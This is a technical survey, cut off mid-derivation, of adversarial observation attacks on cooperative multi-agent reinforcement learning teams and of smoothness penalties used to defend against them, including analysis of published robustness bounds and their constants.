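# Gradient and smoothness regularisation as a defence for multi-agent reinforcement learning against adversarial observations

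## How small errors in observation break a trained team

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents (programs that choose actions) learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. They often form a team, such as the units on one side of a strategy game or robots crossing the same warehouse floor. Their neural networks, like image classifiers, are vulnerable to small, well-chosen changes in their input. Such a change to the numbers one agent receives can make it pick a bad action, which can make the whole team fail its task. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026), the success rate of four path-finding agents trained without a defence fell from 95.8% to 2.5% in the worst of 21 attack settings.

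One family of defences adds a smoothness penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training minimises. The penalty grows when a small change in the input causes a large change in the network's output or loss. Whether this helps depends on what the attacker can do and on how an error spreads through a team.

### Policies, values and local views

With a single agent, each step consists of the agent picking an action, the environment moving to a new state, and the agent receiving a numerical reward. The policy, π, is the rule that turns the information available to the agent into an action or into probabilities over actions. Training aims for a high return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward twenty steps away counts for about 36% of its original value.

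Most methods also estimate how good a situation is. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. An agent with a good Q-function can take the action with the highest Q. Policy-gradient methods, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjust the policy's probabilities directly.

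A team complicates this because no member knows the whole state. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, models the cooperative case as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Each agent receives its own observation, all agents act simultaneously, and the team earns one shared reward. A local policy maps one agent's history of observations and actions to its next action, and the joint policy is the set of local policies. Some researchers use memoryless policies, which depend only on the latest observation. Amato warns that these can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history, though they do well in some simpler problems.

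The dominant way to train a team is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm may use any available information, including the true state, the other agents' policies and a joint estimate of value. After training, each agent acts only on its own history. The term covers many methods, and *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) gives no formal definition because its author knows of none. Two designs are common. In one, a central critic, a network that estimates value for the whole team, guides the training of separate local policies. In the other, each agent has its own Q-function, and another network combines their outputs into a joint value. QMIX, the method used in most of the StarCraft experiments below, is of the second kind. Its mixing network is monotonic, meaning that a rise in one agent's Q-value never lowers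 the joint value, so each agent can pick its own best action without consulting the others.

Many teams also share parameters, so one set of network weights serves every agent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the usual way to let the network distinguish between agents, which is to include each agent's index in its observation. Sharing greatly reduces the training needed, but it also gives every agent the same weaknesses. Nothing in this arrangement checks one agent's observation against another's at execution.

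### What the attacker may change

The attack changes only the agent's observation, not the environment. The agent receives o + δ instead of the true observation o, and its policy acts on that altered input. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of the change by requiring ‖δ‖ ≤ ε in some stated norm.

The choice of norm affects how large a perturbation δ a given budget ε allows. The l∞ norm of δ is its largest absolute entry, so an l∞ budget lets the attacker change every entry by up to ε at once. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared entries, so an attacker with an l2 budget must divide it among the entries. Ahmed's agents each receive 75 numbers. For them, an l∞ budget of 0.2 allows a perturbation of l2 length 0.2 × √75, or about 1.7, which is more than eight times what an l2 budget of 0.2 would allow. Comparing values of ε between papers requires checking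 both the norm and the scale of the features.

The natural measure of harm is the robustness gap, which is the return or success rate on unaltered observations (clean performance) minus the same figure under a stated attack and budget (attacked performance).

To find a harmful δ, most attackers follow gradients. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) for image classifiers. Near the current input, the loss L is approximately linear:

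L(o + δ) ≈ L(o) + δ · ∇ₒL

Here ∇ₒL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the observation. Under an l∞ budget, the δ that raises this expression most moves every entry by the full ε, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₒL)

The predicted rise in loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. When there are many entries, their small contributions add up, so a change too small to notice in any one feature can still change a decision. Random noise of the same size raises the loss far less because its effects mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues found that image networks trained on such noise still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM examples, about as many as a network with no special training (89.4%). Training on FGSM examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

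They took this as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. That explanation now looks doubtful, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. FGSM still works as an attack, but curvature in the loss is a good reason to take more than one step.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test for image classifiers:

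oₖ₊₁ = Π(oₖ + α · sign(∇ₒL(oₖ)))

The attack takes small steps of size α, recomputes the gradient after each one, and uses the projection Π to bring the result back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Researchers restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better. An accurate estimate of robustness may still take thousands of steps, according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025).

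Unlike an image, an agent's observation has no correct label, so Ahmed uses the action that the policy prefers on the clean observation. The attack raises the loss on that action until the policy prefers another. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks*, do much the same for each agent in a QMIX team. They note that the method is limited because it pushes an agent away from its best action without steering it towards the worst one.

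A one-step view of the attack also ignores that a mistake which looks harmless now may lead to disaster ten steps later. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) provides a formal model of the attack over a whole episode, for a single agent. In this state-adversarial Markov decision process, an adversary ν replaces the true state s with a state ν(s) from an allowed set B(s). The agent acts according to π(a | ν(s)), while the environment moves on from the true s. Ordinary partial observability does not cover this case because it assumes that fixed probabilities determine what the agent observes, whereas this adversary picks the worst allowed observation for the agent's policy.

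The worst-case value of a fixed policy is well defined, and one can compute it by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation with a minimum over B(s). Finding the best policy is harder. In a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, the adversary passes off one state as another, so the policy that is optimal without an adversary always picks the wrong action and earns nothing, while a random policy still collects some reward. They also prove that there may be no policy that is best in every state. Defenders therefore cannot count on a single ideal solution, and approximate remedies such as a smoothness penalty compete with other approximations.

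Guo and colleagues extend the model to teams. In their state-adversarial Dec-POMDP, an adversary perturbs the observations of M of the N agents, each within its own allowed set. Their experiments use the extreme case, M = N, and perturb every agent's observation at every step. A team that withstands an attack on one member may well fail when all of them are attacked.

### How one wrong action spreads

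Suppose two robots approach each other near a side passage, and the first should step aside. An attack makes the first robot see a wall in the passage, so it keeps going and the second robot cannot move. The second robot's observation is accurate, but it shows a teammate somewhere a competent teammate would not be. Teammates mostly behaved sensibly during training, so the second robot's policy has had little practice with this situation, and if it chooses poorly, it puts a third robot in the same position. Ahmed describes this jam and adds that a shared network makes it worse, because the same weights turn the same altered input into the same wrong action in every agent.

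A team also makes many decisions in an episode, and each one gives an attack another chance to cause an error. Four agents acting for 64 steps make 256 choices. If an attack flipped each choice independently with a probability of only 1%, about 92% of episodes would contain at least one flipped action. Most flips do no lasting harm, but a single one in a narrow corridor can be enough to make the team fail.

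*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) is an early demonstration of an observation attack on a cooperative team. The target was a QMIX team of five StarCraft units, two Stalkers and three Zealots, on the map 2s3z, where the team faces an identical enemy force. The attacker could alter only one Stalker's observations. A separate network first learned, by reinforcement learning, which of the Stalker's actions would hurt the team most. A gradient-based search then altered the Stalker's observation until its policy chose that action. Team reward fell from 20 to 9.4, and the win rate fell from 98.9% to zero.

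Lin and colleagues point out that such an attack is hard to design because it is difficult to estimate how one agent's mistake will affect the team's reward. The first stage of their attack addresses this problem.

The other four units received unaltered observations throughout, but the team never won. A smoothness penalty can make the Stalker's action harder to flip, but it doesn't train the other four units to cope when the action does flip.

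Later attacks confirmed the weakness. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the same arrangement, attacking one Stalker in a QMIX-trained team on 2s3z, and reduced team reward further than an earlier attack designed for cooperative teams. Attackers may not need the network's weights. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that uses only the agents' observations and, in two StarCraft environments, is nearly as strong as one with full access to the model.

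### Threats that look similar

An attacker can cause the same damage by controlling one agent's actions directly, without altering any observations, so this attack requires different defences. Penalising that agent's policy for sensitivity to observations cannot restrain the agent, because the attacker supplies the policy. The other agents receive accurate observations of its bad behaviour.

Changed dynamics are also a separate problem. If a robot's load is heavier than in training, its usual action may be wrong even when its observation is exact. Zhang and colleagues treat that case as a robust Markov decision process, in which the agent observes the true state and the worst case concerns how the environment responds. Attackers can also tamper with rewards. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests attacks on states,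 rewards and actions separately, and under its reward attack the StarCraft agents fled from their opponents together. A good score against one of these threats is weak evidence of robustness to the others.

### Two surfaces with one name

Researchers use "loss landscape" for two different things, and the confusion matters here because methods exist for flattening each. The loss depends both on the network's weights θ and on the observation o. Training holds the data fixed and moves the weights downhill. An attacker holds the weights fixed and moves the observation uphill. The formula in which Mądry and colleagues state the goal of robust training contains both movements:

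min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, o + δ, y) ]

Here y is the correct output. The inner maximum of the loss is taken over the observation, and the outer minimum is taken over the weights.

A network's output can be insensitive to small changes in its weights but very sensitive to small changes in its observations. For example, if a network has a single weight w = 100 and receives the observation o = 0.01, its output w × o is 1. Adding 0.01 to the weight changes the output by 0.0001, but adding 0.01 to the observation doubles it.

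An attacker who alters observations exploits how steeply the loss changes with the observation. To a first approximation, FGSM raises the loss by ε times the L1 norm of the gradient ∇ₒL, so training that shrinks this gradient directly weakens the attack. Making the loss flat with respect to the weights could help only if this also made it flatter with respect to the observation, and that link needs separate argument and evidence.

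## What a smooth policy guarantees under attack

If a policy reacts only slightly to a slight change in its observation, an attacker has little to work with. Turning that intuition into a guarantee requires a measure of how strongly a policy reacts. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, call a policy π L-smooth if every pair of states s and s′ satisfies

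‖π(·|s) − π(·|s′)‖₁ ≤ L‖s − s′‖

The left side sums the absolute changes in the action probabilities. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 when they have no action in common. L is the policy's Lipschitz constant. With L = 1, a perturbation of size 0.01 can move at most half a percentage point of probability between actions.

This definition excludes agents that always take their top-ranked action, as QMIX agents do after training. Where two actions tie, the probability of each jumps between 0 and 1, so no finite L satisfies the definition on continuous observations. For these agents, the useful smoothness is in the Q-values. If a perturbation can change each Q-value by at most Kε, the chosen action cannot change when its Q-value exceeds the next highest by more than 2Kε. The results of Bukharin and colleagues concern policies that sample actions from smoothly varying probabilities.

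### How much value an attack can take

Suppose all rewards lie between −1 and 1, and an attacker may shift the observation by up to ε at every step. Write π̃ for the policy as it behaves under attack. Bukharin and colleagues prove that

|V^π(s) − V^π̃(s)| ≤ 2Lε/(1−γ)²

The bound holds in any environment, however abruptly its rewards or dynamics change, and it allows the attack to vary over time.

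The proof separates two kinds of harm, the first of which is the immediate effect on reward. The attack changes the action probabilities by at most Lε in total, and no reward is larger than 1 in size, so the expected reward at each step changes by at most Lε. The discounted sum of these changes over the episode is at most Lε/(1−γ).

The attack also does harm because different actions lead to different states. One step of attack changes the probabilities of the next states by at most Lε. Later steps cannot magnify that difference, because passing two probability distributions through the same transition rule never moves them further apart. Each step of attack can add another Lε, so after t steps the difference is at most tLε. The discounted sum of its effects on rewards is at most γLε/(1−γ)².

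The two amounts add up to exactly Lε/(1−γ)². The printed proof rounds the smaller one up, which introduces the factor of 2, so the true bound is half the stated one.

The table shows both versions for L = 1 and ε = 0.01. The last column gives the actual loss in a simple environment that is not from the paper and is described below.

| γ | Widest possible gap in value | Printed bound | Bound without the spare factor of 2 | Loss in the trap environment |
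|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 2 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 8 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 67 |

A bound of 2 is a meaningful guarantee at γ = 0.9, where values lie between −10 and 10. At γ = 0.99, values lie between −100 and 100, so no attack could reduce the value by more than 200, and the printed bound adds no information. Most deep reinforcement learning uses discount factors near the bottom of the table.

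A better proof could not tighten the bound much. Suppose an agent earns +1 per step as long as it chooses the safe action, but a single wrong choice drops it into a trap where it earns −1 per step forever. Without an attack, it always chooses correctly. An attack within the budget gives it a 0.5% chance of a wrong choice at each step, the most that L = 1 and ε = 0.01 permit. The expected loss is then 0.96 at γ = 0.9 and 67 at γ = 0.99. Any bound that assumes nothing about the environment has to cover this case. A warehouse jam that never clears is a trap of this kind. Where agents can recover from mistakes, the real loss may be far below the bound.

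### Whether a smooth policy can also be a good one

A policy that ignores its observation has L = 0 and loses no return under attack, though its return may be very low even without one. Bukharin and colleagues' other two results address whether smoothness is compatible with high return, and these do need assumptions about the environment. They call an environment smooth if, for any fixed action, moving from s to s′ changes the reward by at most L_r‖s − s′‖ and the next-state probabilities by at most L_P‖s − s′‖ in total.

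In a smooth environment, value functions are smooth too. Nearby states give similar rewards and lead to similar next states, and no value is larger than 1/(1−γ) in size. It follows that the Q-function of any policy, smooth or not, has a Lipschitz constant in the state of at most

L_Q = L_r + γL_P/(1−γ)

If the policy is also L-smooth, its value function V has a Lipschitz constant of at most L/(1−γ) + L_Q.

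The existence result builds on this and guarantees, for any tolerance τ > 0, a policy whose value is within 2τ/(1−γ) of the optimum in every state and whose Lipschitz constant is at most |A| log|A| L_Q/τ, where |A| is the number of actions. The policy is a softmax of the optimal Q-function Q\*, so it chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(ηQ\*(s, a)), where η = log|A|/τ. Raising η concentrates the probability on the best action, which reduces the loss in return but makes the policy switch more steeply between actions.

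The printed proof has a gap. It bounds the total probability of clearly inferior actions by an expression that is supposed to be at most τ, but with the chosen η that expression can be as large as 1. The theorem still holds, because the average Q-value under a softmax falls short of the best one by at most log|A|/η, which equals τ. With this repair, the policy is within τ/(1−γ) of the optimum, a tighter bound than the one stated in the theorem.

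A more serious limitation is the definition of a smooth environment. It compares next states by their probabilities, so two different outcomes that are each certain are at distance 2 however close together they are. If a robot's next position follows exactly from its current position and its action, two starting points that are very close together give next-state distributions at distance 2, and no finite L_P satisfies the definition. Bukharin and colleagues name physics simulators such as MuJoCo as naturally smooth environments, but deterministic simulated motion fails their condition. Some randomness in the motion would restore smoothness. A distance that measures how far the probability has to move would also restore it, but the proofs would have to change.

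They discuss environments that are only partly smooth, such as a lunar lander task whose reward jumps at touchdown or on a crash, and expect the best policy there to be smooth in most states. They argue that the optimal policy in an abrupt environment is typically fragile, so a smooth policy may beat it under perturbation despite performing worse on clean observations. The argument is plausible, but none of the theorems proves it.

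The paper does not combine the existence result with the attack bound, but this can be done. A small τ gives up little return but makes L large, and the bound on the loss from an attack grows with L. For one agent with five actions, L_r = L_P = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the best choice of τ guarantees only that the attacked value is within about 25 of the optimum, even with the tighter constants derived here for both theorems. Values in this problem span only 20, so any policy would meet that guarantee. The theorems show that near-optimal smooth policies exist, but not that they are smooth enough to withstand a given attack.

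Bukharin and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide network can approximate a smooth function while staying smooth itself. For a target with bounded second derivatives, the width their proof requires grows roughly as the allowed error raised to the power −d, where d is the number of inputs. With observations of 75 numbers, like those of Ahmed's path-finding agents, and an allowed error of 0.1, the network would need on the order of 10⁷⁵ hidden units.

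### What changes with several agents

All of these proofs concern a single decision-maker. Bukharin and colleagues remark that the results apply unchanged to cooperative teams, with s as the joint state and a as the joint action of all the agents. The attack bound keeps its form, but L then describes the whole team, and its size depends on the number of agents. The derivations for teams in the rest of this section are not in the paper, but they use the steps of its proofs.

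When agents act independently, the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' individual action probabilities. Replacing one agent's clean distribution with its attacked one changes the joint distribution by exactly as much as it changes that agent's own distribution, because the probabilities of the other agents' actions sum to 1. If the distributions are replaced one agent at a time, the total change is therefore at most the sum of the individual changes. If the attacker perturbs the observations of k agents by at most ε each, and each agent's policy is L-smooth, the joint policy changes by at most kLε.

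The rest of the proof uses only this total, so the loss is at most

kLε/(1−γ)²

or twice that with the printed constant. For four attacked agents with L = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 4 (8 as printed) out of a possible 20. At γ = 0.99, two attacked agents are enough to push even the tighter version to 200, where it becomes vacuous.

Choosing another norm does not remove the factor k. If the norm is the largest entry of the joint observation, the joint budget stays at ε but the team's Lipschitz constant can reach kL. If the norm is Euclidean length, the joint budget and the constant each grow by a factor of √k. Agents that receive accurate observations add nothing to the bound, but the bound can be large even for small k if L is large. Lin and colleagues perturbed only one StarCraft unit, and its team still lost every game.

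The guarantee is weaker still for policies with memory. The proof assumes that each action depends only on the current observation, but many teams use policies that depend on the history, so a perturbation can also affect an agent's later actions. In the worst case, the policy is equally sensitive to every past observation, and the change in its action probabilities can reach (t+1)Lε at step t. Repeating the same sums then gives a bound of Lε/(1−γ)³ for one agent, which is ten times the earlier figure at γ = 0.9. Policies avoid most of this increase if the influence of past observations fades quickly.

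The existence result weakens more when applied to teams. Its Lipschitz constant contains the factor |A| log|A|, and for a team |A| is the number of joint actions. For one agent with five actions, the factor is about 8. Four such agents have 5⁴ = 625 joint actions, which raises it to about 4,024. Most of this growth comes from a loose step in the proof, which adds up the changes in all the Q-values. The total change in softmax probabilities is at most η times the largest change in any one Q-value. Using this bound instead reduces the factor to log|A|, which is about 1.6 for one agent and 6.4 for four, growing in proportion to the number of agents.

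Even with a tighter constant, a decentralised team may be unable to execute the policy, because the softmax needs the full state and a joint choice of actions, and the team has neither.

The theorem can fail when agents choose their actions separately, even if every agent observes the full state. For example, suppose two robots meet head-on and must both pass on the left or both pass on the right. Both observe a number s between −1 and 1. The team's reward is (1−s)/2 if both pass on the left, (1+s)/2 if both pass on the right, and −1 if their choices differ. The next s is random, whatever they do. This environment meets the definition of smoothness, with L_r = 1/2 and L_P = 0.

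Near s = −1 both robots should choose left, and near s = 1 both should choose right. If the first robot's probability of choosing right is continuous and crosses one half, the robots mismatch half the time at the crossing point, whatever the second robot does, and the team loses at least 0.75 compared with the best joint action. If the probability never crosses one half, the team loses at least that much at one of the ends. Every pair of continuous, independent policies therefore loses at least 0.75 at some s, however large the policies' Lipschitz constants are.

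A joint policy can avoid this problem by choosing "both right" with probability (1+s)/2 and "both left" otherwise. This policy has L = 1, never mismatches and never loses more than 0.125 in a step. Independent robots could copy it if both saw the same random number before choosing. Without that shared number, they have to switch abruptly or accept some collisions, and a smoothness penalty pushes them towards accepting collisions.

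### Bounds that use total variation

Three years before the ERNIE paper, as the work of Bukharin and colleagues is known after its training method, Zhang and colleagues had derived a similar bound for a single agent. It measures the change in a policy by total variation, D_TV, which is half the L1 distance and so runs from 0 to 1. If the largest reward has size R, the strongest attack lowers the value in any state by at most

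α · max over s and over ŝ in B(s) of D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)), with α = 2R[1 + γ/(1−γ)²]

This inequality depends only on the largest change in the policy's output that a perturbation within the attacker's budget can cause, not on a Lipschitz constant for the whole policy. It justifies state-adversarial regularisation, which penalises that change.

The constant is slightly wrong. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trace the error to a missing factor of 1/(1−γ) in one term, and prove for a single agent that

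J(π) − J(π^wc) ≤ 2R/(1−γ)² · E[D_TV(π, π^wc)]

Here J is the expected return, and π^wc is the policy under the strongest attack. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the constant rises from 182 to 200. The trap environment shows why the correction is needed. Its total variation is 0.005, so the original formula limits the loss to 0.91, but the actual loss is 0.96, which is within the corrected limit of 1. For an L-smooth policy, the corrected formula gives Lε/(1−γ)², which is the bound from the ERNIE proof without its unnecessary factor of 2.

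The expectation matters more in practice than the constant. In the 2020 version, a single fragile state determines the whole bound, even if the agent almost never visits it. Andam and colleagues instead take a discount-weighted average over the states the policy visits when nobody attacks it, so a defender can estimate the average from clean episodes. If those episodes come from an earlier version of the policy, the bound needs an extra term for how much the policy has changed since.

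The corrected bound is informative only when it is below the widest possible gap, 2R/(1−γ), which requires an average total variation below 1−γ. Total variation is the smallest possible probability that a choice drawn from one distribution differs from a choice drawn from the other. For the bound to be informative at γ = 0.99, the attack must change fewer than one decision in a hundred. In a team, the total variations of the attacked agents add up, so the sum across four attacked agents must stay below 0.01. For agents that always take the top-ranked action, total variation is 1 in states where an attack can flip the action and 0 elsewhere, so the average that must stay below 1−γ is the share of visited states where a flip is possible.

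Total variation is awkward to compute for many policies, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. Pinsker's inequality links the two:

D_TV ≤ √(D_KL/2)

Guaranteeing a total variation below 0.01 in this way requires a KL divergence below 0.0002. For a policy that draws one continuous action from a normal distribution with fixed spread, this means the attack may shift the mean by no more than 2% of the standard deviation. The KL penalty during training can look tiny and still be far too large for any guarantee at γ = 0.99.

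### What a vacuous bound is good for

The bounds show that changes in the action probabilities are worth penalising, because an attacker who perturbs observations can lower the return only through those changes. The loss that the bounds permit grows in proportion to the budget and the number of attacked agents, and with the square of the horizon 1/(1−γ).

They are much less useful for setting the strength of a penalty. Andam and colleagues note that earlier methods generally leave constants such as α out of the training loss, because multiplying the penalty by such a large number would make it outweigh the return. Their own method, which tunes the penalty weight automatically, does use the constants, but it replaces the largest possible reward with the largest one observed and rescales the gradients.

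A falling bound can also be misleading. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) estimates a single-agent network's Lipschitz constant by multiplying the norms of its weight matrices, then inserts the result into the 2020 bound with its uncorrected constant. Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, cannot raise those norms, so it cannot raise the bound. The paper concludes that pruning never makes a policy less robust, which does not follow.

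Suppose two hidden units carry the same feature x, and the output is ten times the first minus ten times the second. The output is always 0, so no attack can change it. If one of the two output weights is pruned, the output becomes 10x or −10x and an attacker can change it by changing x, even though the product of the norms has fallen from 20 to about 14. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose in practice. Their experiments on simulated robots, in which moderate pruning often improved robustness, are better evidence for pruning than their theorem is.

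Finally, a guarantee requires an upper bound on how far the policy's output can change. The usual gradient search gives only a lower bound, because it may miss a stronger perturbation. Convex relaxation, which Andam and colleagues use in training, gives an upper bound by computing guaranteed ranges for a network's outputs over all allowed inputs. A penalty value found by gradient search may still be a good training signal, but putting it into any of these formulas does not certify the policy.

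## Choosing a penalty on sensitivity to observations

A smoothness penalty R enters training as an extra term:

total loss = L_RL + λR

L_RL is the ordinary loss of the learning algorithm, and λ is the penalty weight. Published defences differ mainly in the penalty R. The versions that need the least computation measure a slope at the clean observation, while those that need more search the whole perturbation budget or compute guaranteed limits on the output. Each version can be close to zero while some weakness remains, so the choice depends on which weaknesses an attacker could use.

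### The slope of a loss

An input-gradient penalty follows from the linear approximation behind FGSM. For a loss ℓ and an l∞ budget, that approximation gives

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(o + δ) ≈ ℓ(o) + ε‖∇ₒℓ‖₁

Setting R = ‖∇ₒℓ‖₁ therefore lowers the worst loss within the budget, as long as the loss is nearly linear there. Under an L2 budget, the worst δ points along the gradient, so the penalty uses the Euclidean norm ‖∇ₒℓ‖₂ instead of the L1 norm.

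There is no correct label, so the penalty can use the loss that Ahmed's attack increases, −log π(a\*|o), where a\* is the action the agent prefers on the clean observation. If the agent ranks actions by Q-value, the penalty can instead use the highest Q-value among the other actions minus the Q-value of a\*, max over a ≠ a\* of Q(o, a) − Q(o, a\*). If actions are continuous, each component of the action has its own gradient with respect to the observation, and the penalty can be the norm of the matrix of these gradients.

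Some other losses are unsuitable for this penalty. The divergence between the policy's output and its own clean output has zero slope at the clean observation, so penalising that slope does nothing. The PPO loss is unreliable because its slope is the slope of log π(a|o) scaled by the advantage, an estimate of how much better the sampled action was than the policy's average. When that estimate is zero, the penalty is also zero, even if the policy is highly sensitive to changes in the observation.

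Reducing R requires its derivative with respect to the weights θ, but R already contains the derivative ∇ₒℓ. Double backpropagation therefore uses two backward passes. The first computes ∇ₒℓ and records the operations, and the second runs through that record to the weights. This gives the product of the matrix of mixed second derivatives with the vector sign(∇ₒℓ), without forming the full matrix. The extra computation is typically a small multiple of that for an ordinary update. A simpler version holds the direction d = sign(∇ₒℓ) fixed and penalises [ℓ(o + hd) − ℓ(o)]/h for a small step h, which requires only first derivatives. At h = ε, the numerator is the rise in loss under FGSM, so this version comes close to training on FGSM examples.

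A policy can lower the penalty by becoming more confident, without becoming harder to attack. For example, suppose a policy with two actions chooses the first with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = 3o₁ + 4o₂. At z = 2, p is 0.88 and ‖∇ₒℓ‖₁ is 0.83. Multiplying both weights by ten leaves the preferred action unchanged for every observation, but raises z to 20 and shrinks the gradient norm to about 0.0000001. An l∞ perturbation slightly larger than 2/7, or about 0.29, flips the preferred action both before and after the change. The flat loss may also mislead gradient-based tests, a failure known as gradient masking.

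Penalising the slope of z itself closes this loophole, because that slope grows tenfold when the weights do. However, the penalty still measures the slope only at the clean observation, and a network that is flat there can become steep a short distance away, within the perturbation budget.

### The largest change in the policy's output

A worst-case consistency penalty compares the output at the clean observation with the output at the most damaging observation nearby. Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, define it for a single agent as

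R = average over visited states s of [ max over ŝ within ε of s of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)) ]

where D measures the difference between two outputs. Their method, SR²L, was meant mainly to speed up learning by narrowing the range of policies that training considers, with robustness as a further benefit. For random policies, D is the Jeffreys divergence, the average of the KL divergences in the two directions. For policies that output one definite action, D is the squared Euclidean distance between the actions.

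The direction of the KL divergence matters when the change is large. Suppose a policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and an attack makes both 0.5. The divergence is 0.64 from the clean distribution to the attacked one but 1.61 in the other direction, because an action that was rare has become common. The Jeffreys divergence is 1.13. For small changes, all three are nearly equal.

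Shen and colleagues also offer a penalty on the critic, the squared difference (Q(s, a) − Q(ŝ, a))². This penalty is a weaker defence when a separate policy network chooses the agent's actions. Suppose Q(s, a) = −c(a − m(s))², where m(s) is the best action. If c is small, Q hardly changes with s, but m(s) may still jump from one action to another, and the policy network learns to output m(s).

Zhang and colleagues derived similar penalties from their bound on the harm an attack can do, also for a single agent. SA-PPO, their version for PPO with continuous actions, covers policies that draw each action from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and a covariance matrix Σ that does not depend on the state. The KL divergence then reduces to a distance between means:

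R = max over ŝ in B(s) of ½(μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

The optimiser could shrink this expression by making the policy's actions noisier, which would not help an agent that executes the mean action after training. Zhang and colleagues write the penalty as a function of the mean network's weights only, and an implementation should likewise block the penalty's gradient from reaching Σ.

For deterministic policies, they penalise the distance ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖₂ multiplied by √(2/π)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise they add to the actions to make total variation meaningful. The printed constant is twice what a total variation running from 0 to 1 gives, but this only rescales λ. Not squaring the distance matters more, because the pressure to reduce a difference stays constant as the difference shrinks, whereas under SR²L's squared distance it weakens.

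An agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value needs a different penalty, because only a change of ranking affects what it does. Zhang and colleagues use

R = max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a\* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*)], −c }

where a\* is the best action at the clean state and c is a small positive constant. The penalty stops pushing once a\* leads every rival by at least c throughout the budget. A penalty on the distance between whole vectors of Q-values wastes effort in comparison. If a perturbation raises every Q-value by 5, the agent still takes the same action, but the distance is large. The ranking penalty has a cost early in training, when a\* is often wrong and the penalty entrenches it anyway.

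For teams, Bukharin and colleagues apply the penalty to each agent's own observation and add the results:

total loss = L_RL + λ Σₙ average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D(πₙ(oₙ + δ), πₙ(oₙ)) ]

The penalty uses the KL divergence for stochastic policies and an lₚ norm for deterministic ones, including Q-learning. Summing it over agents matches the bound for teams, in which the changes in the agents' policies also add up. Each agent's search is independent of the others, so all the searches can run in one batch. However, the formula gives every agent equal weight, even though one agent's error in a corridor may block three teammates while another's harms nobody. The sum also grows with team size, so a team of eight incurs roughly twice the penalty of a team of four at the same λ.

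Ahmed's version for robots sharing one network treats the clean output as a fixed target:

R = average of [ max over δ of KL(π_fixed(·|o) ‖ π(·|o + δ)) ]

The clean output is a fixed target, so gradients flow only through the attacked output. Otherwise, training could also reduce the divergence by moving the clean output towards the attacked one. Updates can still change the clean policy because both outputs come from the same weights, but the penalty no longer pushes it towards the attacked output. Fixing the target also means that the KL divergence and the cross-entropy have the same gradient. If the target could move, cross-entropy would also push the clean policy to become more deterministic.

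Searching the whole budget for the largest KL divergence avoids the false improvement seen with the input-gradient penalty. In the two-action example with z = 2, let the l∞ budget be 0.3, just enough to flip the preferred action. Multiplying the weights by ten raises the largest KL divergence from 0.37 to 1.31, whereas it reduced the input-gradient penalty almost to zero.

This protection takes more computation. The inner maximisation takes K gradient steps, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass, before the pass that updates the weights. Ahmed uses five steps, which adds about six forward and backward passes for each observation in the batch. If the search misses the worst perturbation, training does not penalise it. Bukharin and colleagues also found that the competition between search and policy can destabilise team training, and they make the policy update account for how the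 attacker will respond.

### Which directions the divergence measures

A short calculation shows what a consistency penalty measures when δ is small. Write g_a for the gradient of log π(a|o) with respect to the observation and H_a for its matrix of second derivatives. Then

KL(π(·|o) ‖ π(·|o + δ)) ≈ −Σₐ π(a|o) [ g_a · δ + ½ δᵀH_aδ ]

The first term in the brackets disappears because the probabilities always sum to 1, so the average of g_a under the policy is zero. Differentiating that sum twice shows that the average of −H_a equals the average of g_a g_aᵀ. The result is

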